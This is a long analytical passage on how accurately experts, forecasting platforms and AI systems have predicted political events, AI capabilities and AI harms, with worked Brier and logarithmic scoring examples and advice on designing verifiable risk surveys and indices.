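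Scores from years without a disaster can mislead anyone who insures against disasters. In 1997 the study's nuclear specialists put the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years at 5% on average, and the other participants put it at 13%. Nobody used one, so the specialists got better scores, but they would have got worse ones if someone had. Tetlock and colleagues suggest scoring forecasts of catastrophes with the logarithmic score, which is −ln(p) for an event that happens after being given probability p. If one firm gave a 10% chance to a war that then began and another gave it 1%, their Brier scores would be 0.81 and 0.98, which look similar, but their logarithmic scores would be 2.3 and 4.6. The second firm's score would be twice as bad, which better reflects what its clients would have lost by believing it.

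### Scoring the pessimism of political scientists

Bright Line Watch, a group of American political scientists, regularly surveys hundreds of colleagues about democracy in the United States. Several surveys asked for the probability of specific events, such as deadly violence over an election result. In *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events*, Little scored the 69 harmful events that had a clear outcome, with an average of 254 forecasts for each. The experts gave these events an average chance of about 45%, but 22% of them happened. In the October 2024 survey, the average chance was 44%, and 11% of the events happened.

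The quarter of experts who rated American democracy lowest overstated the chance of harmful events by the most, and their forecasts were only slightly better than always forecasting 50%. Specialists in American politics were the most accurate, but they too overstated the chance of harmful events, by nearly 20 percentage points. People who had answered ten or more surveys forecast more accurately than those who had answered one or two.

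The link between low opinion and high forecasts matters most to a buyer of country ratings. It resembles the halo effect in governance scores, and may affect country ratings too. Little could measure the error in these forecasts because the experts stated probabilities. The better record of people who study the country, however, supports rating firms' use of country specialists.

Little corrected the forecasts using how often past events had happened at each stated probability. When individual experts gave a chance between 40% and 50%, the event happened less than 25% of the time, and when they gave more than 90%, it happened 61% of the time. For the median forecast of the whole panel, Little fitted a smooth curve from stated probability to observed frequency and read the corrected forecasts off it. The table compares Brier scores (mean squared errors). The last column shows skill relative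 to a forecaster who gave every event a 22% chance, which would have scored 0.17.

| Forecast | Brier score | Skill against a 22% base rate |
|---|---|---|
| Individual experts, as stated | 0.20 | −18% |
| Individual experts, corrected | 0.14 | 18% |
| Median of the panel, as stated | 0.17 | 0% |
| Median of the panel, corrected | 0.10 | 41% |

The panel's median probabilities had no skill as stated, but they contained useful information. Only 1 of the 40 events with a median below 50% happened, while 13 of the 16 with a median above 75% did. If 22% of all 69 events happened, only about one of the 13 with medians between 50% and 75% did. The panel was good at recognising nearly certain and unlikely events, but it overestimated the chances of events it thought somewhat more likely than not.

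The corrected score of 0.10 is probably too good, because Little describes fitting the curve and measuring the improvement on the same 69 events, with no separate test. The curve also rises from about 1 in 13 to 13 in 16 over a narrow range of forecasts, so the correction for an event near 70% could have been very different if two or three events had turned out differently. For example, it lowered the chance that President Trump would create a board to review generals from 70% to 41%, and the chance that the Senate would lose its parliamentarian, the official who interprets its rules, by June 2025 from 50% to 14%. The parliamentarian kept her job, which is some evidence for the correction.

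Lowering experts' forecasts to correct for past pessimism could also make them less accurate if harmful events become more frequent, because forecasts that used to be too high could turn out to be right. In December 2025 Bright Line Watch launched 39 questions on Metaculus, a website where anyone can forecast events, with $10,000 in prizes for accuracy. By August 2026, 11 of the 37 events (30%) that it was then tracking for 2025 and 2026 had already happened, with more than four months left. These events were different from the 69 that Little scored, so the rates are not directly comparable, but the 30% figure is a reason to recheck the correction.

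Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) compares the experts' July 2026 forecasts with those of Metaculus users and three AI forecasting systems, Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch. The experts answered six questions, all about possible harm to democracy. All the groups and systems gave a low chance that habeas corpus, the right to challenge one's detention in court, would be suspended in 2027–2028 (4% to 11%), and a middling chance that an investigation or prosecution of a leading opponent of the president would be announced (46% to 61%).

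The experts, Metaculus users and AI systems disagreed most about two events. The first was two or more losing candidates in competitive races for governor or senator refusing to concede after the 2026 elections. The experts' corrected forecasts put the chance at 14% and Metaculus users put it at 17%, while the AI systems put it between 26% and 42%. The second was an order in 2027–2028 telling law enforcement to ignore a court ruling. Metaculus users put the chance at 45%, while the experts and AI systems put it between 11% and 24%.

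The forecasts were made before the events, so the comparison shows how closely they agree, not how accurate they are. A single outcome won't settle which forecaster is more accurate either. If two candidates refuse to concede, Mantic's forecast of 42% would add 0.34 to its Brier score and the experts' 14% would add 0.74 to theirs. Otherwise, the forecasts would add 0.18 and 0.02. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) dates Mantic's forecasts to 16 June and the Metaculus figures to 11 August, so Metaculus users also had eight more weeks of news.

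The AI systems did find facts that the human forecasters had missed. One question was whether a senior military leader would join an election campaign or take a civilian executive post. Preseen put the chance at 100% and FutureSearch at 99%, because a former vice admiral had already filed to run for Congress. Metaculus users put it at 7%, and the website later ruled that the event had happened. Both systems also gave over 90% on a question about government contracts for political donors, while Metaculus users gave 13%. That event had also already happened.

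But the same systems were sometimes sure that events had happened when Bright Line Watch did not think they had. Preseen gave a 98% chance that a state had abolished its law against lawsuits meant to silence critics, while Metaculus users gave 3%. Such differences come from different readings of a question's rules. The correlation between Metaculus users' forecasts and the median AI forecast was 0.30 for 2025–2026 and 0.88 for 2027–2028, when no event could already have happened. An analyst could use AI systems to check whether something has already happened, which is a large part of keeping a rating up to date, as long as a person checks the evidence the systems cite.

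### How accurate AI forecasters are

Researchers first tested AI forecasters mainly on questions whose answers were already known. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review that Metaculus published in May 2026, lists several papers that claim to match or beat the best human forecasters on such questions. It reports that in one of them a language model scored 0.0934 on 177 questions after a statistical adjustment, and the human crowd scored 0.0952. Such results are hard to trust because a model may have learned the outcome from its training data, or found it through a search that was supposed to exclude later articles.

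Live tournaments avoid that problem. Metaculus has repeatedly compared a team of the best bots with a team of professional forecasters, hiding the professionals' answers from the bots. When a yes-or-no event happens, the score is 100 × ln(bot team's probability ÷ professionals' probability), so a negative score means the professionals were more accurate.

| Period | Bots' average score against professionals |
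|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| January–April 2026 | −1.25 |

In the spring of 2025 the professionals typically gave about 22% more probability than the bots to what happened. By early 2026 they gave about 1% more, a gap that luck could easily explain over 99 questions. Nine of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, so the bots' strength came from combining several of them. The questions ranged from elections to Tesla's car deliveries and had answers within about five months, so they test general short-term forecasting more than political risk.

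ForecastBench, an ongoing project of the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, compares AI systems with superforecasters. In July 2026 the institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically level with the superforecasters' median forecast. The best came from Cassi AI, and others came from xAI and Google DeepMind. However, the superforecasters last took part in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would have done on newer questions, and that estimate gets less reliable with time.

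Some of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price works as a probability. Dominus (2026) points out in *The Copier Line* that forecasters saw the market price before they answered. Of the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by 11 August, 442 did worse than that price, and none reliably beat it after allowing for the number of forecasters. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. When an event has a busy market, a bank may therefore do best to use the price as its estimate.

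Few markets exist on whether a particular government will seize a mine or block the transfer of profits. For those risks, ForecastBench's other questions are a better guide, because software generates them from records such as share prices, economic statistics and ACLED, a database of political violence. The Forecasting Research Institute counted 17 AI submissions ranked above the superforecasters on these questions in July 2026, though many of the differences were within the margin of error. The institute cautions that such questions suit AI systems, which can quickly look up long series of data and work out base rates. Making monthly estimates of how often an event happens in 140 countries is the same kind of work.

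## How accurate have expert surveys about AI been?

Unlike the Davos and Allianz surveys, some surveys of AI experts ask for probabilities, and enough of the forecast dates have passed to score the answers. Experts and superforecasters have mostly underestimated what AI systems would soon be able to do. Insurers and governments care more about the harm AI might cause, but few forecasts of that harm have reached their target dates.

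### What the surveys ask

The longest-running series comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at leading machine learning conferences, and 2,778 of them replied in 2023. The main question was when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast was a 50% chance by 2060 in the 2022 survey and by 2047 in the 2023 survey.

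Small changes of wording moved the answers much further than that. The table shows two pairs of similar questions from the 2023 survey.

| Question | Combined or median answer |
|---|---|
| When is there an even chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people? | 2047 |
| When is there an even chance that machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people? | 2116 |
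| How likely are AI advances to cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power? | 5% |
| How likely is human inability to control advanced AI to cause the same outcome? | 10% |

Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, but the forecast dates for the two are 69 years apart. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more likely than extinction from AI overall. Different respondents answered the two extinction questions, so no individual necessarily contradicted themselves. Many people also answer such questions with 5% or 10%, so a few different answers can move the median from one to the other. People asked to name the year in which the chance would reach 50% also gave earlier dates than people asked to give the chance for a fixed year.

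In 2016, Grace and colleagues also asked researchers when machines would achieve particular feats, and some of those forecasts can now be checked. The researchers expected a machine to write a good high-school essay by about 2026 and to match the best entrants in the Putnam, an American university mathematics competition, by about 2050. Chatbots could write such essays by 2023, and AI systems reached top Putnam scores by the end of 2025. But the researchers also gave even odds that a robot would fold laundry as well as a shop assistant by about 2022, and no robot did.

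The Forecasting Research Institute designed its projects to be easier to score. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, with 169 superforecasters and specialists in AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They forecast near-term events and the chance of human extinction, and tried to persuade each other.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the institute's newer project, a monthly survey (LEAP) that began in June 2025. It covers 339 experts from computer science, economics, industry and policy, along with superforecasters and members of the public. Most questions specify in advance the source that will be used to resolve them. Forecasters can win prizes for accuracy, whereas AI Impacts paid participants regardless of accuracy. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey.

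### The first 38 results from the 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known answers by mid-2025. Four of these were about AI's performance on tests. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
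| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Domain experts gave each of the four results 2.2 to 3.7 times the probability that superforecasters did. If the results were independent, multiplying these ratios would favour the domain experts by about 65 to 1. But the same improvement in language models produced all four, so they are closer to one surprise than four, and one surprise favours the domain experts by only 2 or 3 to 1.

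The results on climate technology are a reason not to credit the domain experts with special insight. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram, the superforecasters' was $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. Domain experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air, superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the true figure was 0.01 million. The domain experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

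Individual forecasters did not beat two very simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and another that extended the current trend. The institute explains that many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that moved slowly, and both rules predict these well. The no-change rule would have done badly on the four AI results, so it's a poor guide to the AI part of the tournament.

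The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual, roughly the gap between an average participant and one in the top sixth. There was weak evidence that it beat a forecast of no change and none that it beat extrapolating the trend. But the median couldn't correct an error that most participants shared, such as underestimating AI.

The organisers had also hoped to use short-term accuracy to judge whose views about extinction deserved more trust. They sorted participants into four groups by accuracy and compared the groups' estimates of long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero, so the most accurate participants were about as worried as the others.

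*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) helps to explain why. Participants who were most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. If worried and unworried people agree about the next three years, the events of those years can't show which group is right about 2100. Thirty-eight questions, few of them about AI, would also reveal only a strong link.

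### Forecasts for 2025

A less selective survey produced more accurate forecasts of AI's test scores. In the AI Digest's survey for 2025, 421 people forecast measures of AI progress about a year ahead. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI, the organisers recruited mainly through the social network X and a newsletter. Most respondents had some experience in AI, but few had more than five years. The group already believed in fast progress, with half expecting machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

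The table gives the starting values, median forecasts and results. The starting scores include those of o3, an OpenAI model announced in December 2024, though some respondents saw older figures.

| Measure | Start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: AI research problems (human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified: fixing problems in real software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
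| Cybench: hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: everyday computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the top national problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

On all five tests, the median forecast was closer to the result than the starting score was. The largest miss was on Cybench, where the median was 20 percentage points too low. Based on the reasons that some respondents gave, Epoch AI suggests that some didn't extend the existing trend and others thought companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores for fear of scrutiny.

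The forecasts about the wider world were worse. Revenue was almost twice the median forecast. The starting figure was partly out of date, but Epoch AI calculates that starting from the correct $6.4 billion and tripling it in a year, the fastest growth that many respondents assumed, would still have given a forecast of only $19.2 billion. Respondents also expected public concern to more than quadruple, but it rose by less than half, so a forecast of no change would have been much more accurate.

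Respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise the risk levels it assigned to its models. The median forecasts were 60% for hacking, 65% for acting autonomously, and 30% for helping to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three, so the median forecasts had an average Brier score of (0.4² + 0.35² + 0.7²)/3, or about 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Three questions are too few to judge the respondents' accuracy, and the questions were about a company's rating of itself, not an attack or an accident. OpenAI also dropped a fourth category, persuasion, from its framework during the year, so nobody could score the forecasts about it.

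People who expected human-level AI before 2030 were about as accurate as people who expected it later. Likewise, people in the tournament with different views about extinction were about equally accurate. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* announces a second edition, whose results will show whether the good record on test scores was luck.

### LEAP's forecasts of test scores

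Between June and August 2025, the median LEAP expert forecast that the best AI system would score 31% on FrontierMath by the end of the year, 55% by the end of 2027 and 75% by the end of 2030. About half a year earlier, the AI Digest's respondents had forecast 40% for the end of 2025, which was closer to the actual result of 40.7%.

However, LEAP forecasters gave a range as well as a median. They named one value that they thought had a 25% chance of being too high, and another that had a 75% chance of being too high. To score such a forecast, let q be the stated chance (0.25, 0.5 or 0.75), x the value the forecaster named and y the result:

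- If the result is above the forecast, the penalty is q × (y − x).
- If the result is below the forecast, the penalty is (1 − q) × (x − y).

The experts' typical 25th, 50th and 75th percentile forecasts for the 2025 score were 23.3%, 31% and 41.3%, and the actual score was 40.7%. Their total penalty was about 9.4 (0.25 × 17.4 + 0.5 × 9.7 + 0.25 × 0.6), where lower is better. The public's forecasts of 20%, 27% and 35% give a penalty of 16.3, and using the starting score of 19% for all three would have given about 32.6. The experts were too cautious, but the result fell just inside their range and they did much better than the public or a forecast of no change.

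LEAP's experts did worse after that. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports a score of 87% in mid-2026 on the difficulty levels LEAP had asked about, already above the experts' median forecast for the end of 2030. But that score comes from a revised version of the test. According to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, the corrections raised scores generally, so part of the gap comes from the revision. LEAP's rules require the original problems, so the institute would need someone to run the new models on those before it could score the forecasts for 2027 and 2030.

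Later rounds had similar trouble. In late 2025, LEAP experts forecast that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. That score is weak evidence of the model's ability because, as a reader pointed out below the institute's post, there were only 15 problems and the model solved five. A model that could solve a fifth of such problems would get at least five out of 15 about 16% of the time. The forecast was still far too low, because the question concerned the best score that any model would reach.

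METR, a research organisation, measures AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete, based on how many hours a human expert would need. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey held in April and May 2026, when the best system could complete software tasks of about 1.5 hours with 80% success. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model.

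In the same survey, the median expert thought systems would reach eight hours by 2030, while the median superforecaster said 2028. Getting from 3.1 hours to eight takes about 1.4 doublings, so even if the length doubled only once a year, much slower than it had just been doubling, systems would reach eight hours in the autumn of 2027.

These misses are all in the same direction, but they come from the questions that resolved first. LEAP also has forecasts about how widely people will use AI, such as the share of American taxi trips in driverless cars (7% in 2027) or the share of electricity that AI will use (4% in 2027). Wider use depends on regulators, factories and customers as well as on the models, so the experts could prove right about those forecasts or even too optimistic.

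### The Millennium Prize forecast

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven famous problems, and by 2025 mathematicians had solved only one. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 LEAP experts estimated in August and September 2025 how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help solve, one of the other six. Their median estimates were 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by the end of 2030 and 60% by the end of 2040.

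In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about the equations of fluid flow. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) called it a milestone in the history of mathematics. The 10% forecast for 2027 is a better measure of how surprised the experts should have been than the 60% forecast, which allowed 15 years when the solution came after one. Quoting only the 60% would make the experts look right.

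One solution in 25 years is a rate of 4% a year. At that rate, the chance of at least one more solution would have been about 9% by the end of 2027, 20% by the end of 2030 and 46% by the end of 2040. The median expert's forecasts for 2027 and 2030 almost matched these figures. In effect, the typical expert expected AI to play a large part in solutions over the next five years, but not to speed them up until the 2030s.

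Opinions varied widely around that median, with a quarter of the experts giving at least a 50% chance for 2030 and another quarter giving 10% or less. Those who gave low chances often argued that such problems require new concepts, which language models couldn't produce. Those who gave high chances often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that a solution was close and might come within a year or a year and a half. Hassabis was wrong about which company would find the solution and his date was slightly early, but he was closer than the median expert. The president of the Clay institute said in June 2025 that AI was very far from saying anything serious about these problems. Company leaders make many optimistic predictions, though, and Hassabis's is easy to remember because it nearly came true.

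The official score may be quite different, because the question depends on the Clay institute reporting a solution. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a co-author of the LEAP study, explains that Clay waits at least two years after publication to recognise a solution. Mayland therefore gave only 2% for 2027, but 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. The table scores both sets of forecasts, and its last two rows assume that Clay accepts the proof by 2030.

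| Deadline | Median expert | Brier score | Mayland | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027, if publication is enough | 10% | 0.81 | 2% | 0.96 |
| End of 2027, if Clay's two years must pass | 10% | 0.01 | 2% | 0.00 |
| End of 2030 | 20% | 0.64 | 40% | 0.36 |
| End of 2040 | 60% | 0.16 | 80% | 0.04 |

Mayland's 2027 forecast is either nearly perfect or nearly the worst possible, depending on the rule used to resolve the question. He was more optimistic about AI than the typical expert. Under the strict rule, even the 2030 question is uncertain, because the Clay Mathematics Institute took more than seven years to award the prize for its first solved problem, and the same delay would push the Navier–Stokes decision into 2033.

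LEAP also requires a majority of five specialist mathematicians to agree that AI's part of the work was original, important and unlikely to have been possible without AI. They would have to separate AI's part from people's. The European Mathematical Society notes that the OpenAI paper acknowledges a joint effort by mathematicians and AI models. Quanta Magazine traces the shift in mathematicians' expectations to 2013, when Thomas Hou and Guo Luo found strong evidence that simpler fluid equations could break down. AI's contribution was plainly large, but the vote could still depend on how the mathematicians interpret "unlikely". The wording of another LEAP result, on how fast AI will progress, also caused a dispute in the comments on *Introducing LEAP* (2025), and the institute changed its description.

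LEAP's forecasters had already raised their expectations by the spring of 2026, before the proof. The Forecasting Research Institute asked them again to rate AI's impact by 2040 on a scale where 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, and 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These increases are modest after a run of underestimates, so recency bias does not seem to be the problem. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers a survey that closed on 7 July 2026, two months before the proof, so it cannot show how the proof changed anyone's views.

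### Forecasts of harm

Forecasts of AI capability can be checked against test scores or published proofs within a year or two, but forecasts of harm mostly concern rare events over decades. In the 2022 tournament, the median domain expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Karger and colleagues found that four months of discussion, with rewards for good arguments, barely changed either side's view. Nobody will be able to score the extinction forecasts usefully, because nobody would be alive to do it if extinction happened.

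LEAP has tried to ask about nearer dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert put the chance of one by 2050 at 62%, the median superforecaster at 70% and the public at 35%. If such an event happens, experts think there is a 50% chance that it will come by 2035 and a 25% chance that it will come by 2031. Multiplying these by the experts' 62% gives roughly 31% by 2035 and 16% by 2031.

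The main difficulty in scoring these forecasts will be deciding what counts as AI-driven. The causes experts most often expected were cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, and in both cases investigators may be unable to tell how much of the damage AI caused. Allianz has the same difficulty with its claims.

Some of the institute's other questions will give an answer sooner:

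- Experts expected the losses from cybercrime reported to the FBI, nearly $21 billion in 2025, to reach $25 billion in 2026 if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid.
- They gave an even chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. This did not count, because Anthropic had already released them.
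- They forecast how many of the ten largest economies the Economist Intelligence Unit would class as authoritarian in 2040. Forecasters on this question are predicting a rater's judgment, so an error by the rater would become an error in the score.

Experts forecast the chance that AI will cause a much larger catastrophe by 2100, one that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median forecast was 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Only one kind of progress will happen, so the other forecast can never be scored.

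These forecasts suggest that if the experts have underestimated the speed of progress, their estimates of harm may also be too low. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 25% chance of rapid progress, which would carry a 10% risk of catastrophe, and that slower progress would carry a 2% risk. The overall risk is 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2% = 4%. If a run of surprises leads the expert to raise the chance of rapid progress to 50%, the overall risk rises to 6%.

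But experts who misjudge AI's capabilities won't necessarily misjudge its harms in the same direction. In the AI Digest's survey, people who were roughly right about test scores greatly overestimated public concern. The American political scientists whose forecasts Little scored expected twice as many harmful events as occurred. People who follow a danger closely may underestimate how soon the technology will arrive and still overestimate the harm it will do, so the record on test scores can't show which way their forecasts of harm are wrong.

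Research on biological weapons shows that forecasts of AI capabilities are easier to check than forecasts of the harm they could cause. In a July study by the Forecasting Research Institute (2025), 46 biosecurity experts and 22 top forecasters judged that recent AI capabilities could make a human-caused epidemic two to five times as likely. AI had already passed one critical threshold in early 2025 that most experts hadn't expected it to reach before 2030. Most experts were wrong about the threshold, but nobody knows whether the group was right about the epidemic. If AI raised the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.5% to 2%, for example, the chance of ten years without one would fall only from 95% to 82%, so ten years without one would barely help anyone choose between the two estimates.

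### Indices that grade AI companies

Other organisations rate the companies that build AI instead of forecasting events. The best-known index comes from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. For its AI Safety Index, first published in December 2024, a panel of independent experts grades each company from A to F in six areas: how it assesses risks, the harm its current products do, its safety framework, its plans for controlling very powerful AI, its governance, and how much it tells the public. In the July 2025 edition, Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+, and no company got above a D for its plans to control very powerful AI.

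The index mostly grades what companies have promised, published and put in place. A government might use the grades to press a company for better rules, but they don't include a probability that the company's models will cause harm by some date. Like a good mark for bureaucracy quality in the ICRG, a C+ describes conditions that should matter without estimating how much they matter.

Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index is narrower and scores AI developers on how much they disclose. IMD, a Swiss business school, publishes an AI Safety Clock, which is meant to show how close the world is to losing control of AI. IMD started it in September 2024 at 29 minutes to midnight and had moved it to 20 minutes a year later. The clock can't be proven wrong because its minutes don't correspond to particular events.

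No published study appears to have tested any of these indices against later accidents, misuse or losses. With so few companies, such a test would have little statistical power. If an index grades seven companies and one of them has a serious accident, that company would be among the bottom three 43% of the time by chance alone. The companies also differ in how many people use their models, so a company with hundreds of millions of users might have more accidents than a worse-graded one with few customers. Companies that report their accidents openly would earn better marks for disclosure and also appear to have more accidents, so good grades could seem to predict harm in a careless test.

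## How should surveys and indices of AI risk be designed and scored?

The organisers of AI surveys and indices could start collecting evidence now on whether their forecasts and grades are any good. They can avoid most of the faults of political risk ratings by making inexpensive changes to how they write questions, store answers and report results.

### Questions that can turn out wrong

No later event could prove PRS Group wrong for calling the risk of a new coup in Mali "very high", or the World Economic Forum wrong for its severity ratings of AI. A survey organiser should instead ask for the probability that an event will happen by a deadline, and name the source that will settle whether it did. For example, the organiser could ask for the probability that an event in 2028 will kill ten or more people in the United States and that a court or official investigator will name a fault in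 an AI system as one of the causes. The organiser also has to say how long to wait for that finding, because accident investigations can take more than a year.

Cause is the hardest part of the question to define. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) reviews more than 750 incidents and concludes that some uncertainty about cause, extent of harm and severity is unavoidable. If an official investigator decides the cause, the uncertainty remains, but the organiser can't settle a doubtful case in the panel's favour. However, the question then misses harms that no official investigates.

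For harms that happen often, a count works better than a yes-or-no question. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) offers a template that asks how many countable harms occur in a stated period among a stated group with a stated exposure to AI. In its example, the group is conversations between American users and chatbots, the exposure is a user seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and the harm is a reply that encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them. The template requires the organiser to state the denominator, which the Forum and Allianz leave out.

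The answer format also matters, especially for small probabilities. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, describes a 2023 survey that asked people to estimate the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median was 5% when they answered in percent, and 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" beside examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning. The medians differ by a factor of 750,000, and no outcome can show which is closer, so organisers should give each format to a random half of the panel and publish both results.

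Organisers should also keep measures of present conditions apart from forecasts. The ICRG's political score combines a country's current fighting with the threat of a coup, so when the score falls, a reader can't tell how much of the change reflects events that have already happened and how much reflects prediction. Indices of AI companies could easily develop the same fault. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 and fell to 40 in 2025. The fall means that companies disclosed less about their models, which may or may not make an accident more likely. If a publisher prints such a score in one column and a panel's probability of a specific harm in another, researchers can later check whether low scores came before harm.

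### Separate answers and a fixed record

Ten raters whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 provide only about as much information as 1.8 independent raters. Showing panellists the average too early can make their errors correlated and so lose most of the benefit of having a panel. According to results that Dominus collected, someone who copied the displayed market price would have outscored most of the field on ForecastBench's market questions. *FutureEval Spring Results* explains that Metaculus hid its professionals' answers from the bots to prevent such copying.

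Panellists can still learn from each other if the organiser collects answers twice. Each person first answers alone, then sees the panel's median and the best arguments on each side and answers again. By keeping both sets and scoring them separately, the organiser can find out whether discussion made the answers more accurate or only more similar.

The organiser should store every forecast unaltered, with its date. A dated file from January 2026 would have made PRS Group's claim about Iran's falling score much easier to check. Dated records matter more when AI systems make the forecasts, because developers can test a new model on old questions whose answers may already have leaked to it. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes this weakness.

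A commercial firm may not want to give away forecasts that clients pay for. It could instead publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the file, a short code that anyone can compute from the file and that changes if a single number does. When the firm releases the forecasts a year or two later, readers can recompute the code to confirm that nobody has edited them. The archive should include dropped questions, since a firm that quietly removes its worst questions will look better than it is.

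### Twenty questions and three events

Suppose a panel answers 20 questions about harms that AI might cause in the coming year, and 3 of the events happen. The table compares three sets of answers. The skill column shows the improvement over answering every question with the base rate of 15%.

| Answers | Squared errors, 3 events | Squared errors, 17 non-events | Brier score | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
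| 30% for every question | 3 × 0.7² = 1.47 | 17 × 0.3² = 1.53 | 0.150 | −18% |
| 15% for every question | 3 × 0.85² = 2.17 | 17 × 0.15² = 0.38 | 0.1275 | 0% |
| 50% for five questions, including all 3 events, and 5% for the rest | 3 × 0.5² = 0.75 | 2 × 0.5² + 15 × 0.05² = 0.54 | 0.064 | 50% |

The panel that said 30% every time expected six events, but only three happened. Its high forecasts lost more points on the events that didn't happen than they gained on those that did, so it scored worse than someone who knew only the base rate. The panel that picked out five questions expected 3.25 events (5 × 0.5 + 15 × 0.05), close to the actual three, and it gave higher probabilities to the questions where events happened.

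If any probability of 30% or more counts as a warning, both panels warned of all 3 events, but the first also gave 17 false alarms and the second only 2. Publishing only the hits would make the panels look equal. Similarly, the EIU's 2009 list of 95 countries at high or very high risk would look impressive if readers saw only the governments that fell.

Someone who picked five of the 20 questions at random would include all three events less than 1% of the time, so luck is an unlikely explanation for the better panel's score. If the five questions included only two of the events, the same probabilities would give a skill of 14%, and a random choice would do at least that well about one time in seven. With one event among the five, the skill would be −21%. One year of a 20-question annual survey can therefore be enough to identify an excellent panel, but distinguishing a fairly good panel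 from a lucky one would take several years.

The 15% baseline is slightly unfair to the panels, because nobody could know the base rate until the year was over. Organisers should set the baseline in advance, using earlier years. The choice hardly matters in this example, since always stating 10% and always stating 20% both score 0.13. Organisers can also correct a panel's habitual pessimism, as Little did with Bright Line Watch's experts, if they fit the correction to earlier questions and test it on later ones.

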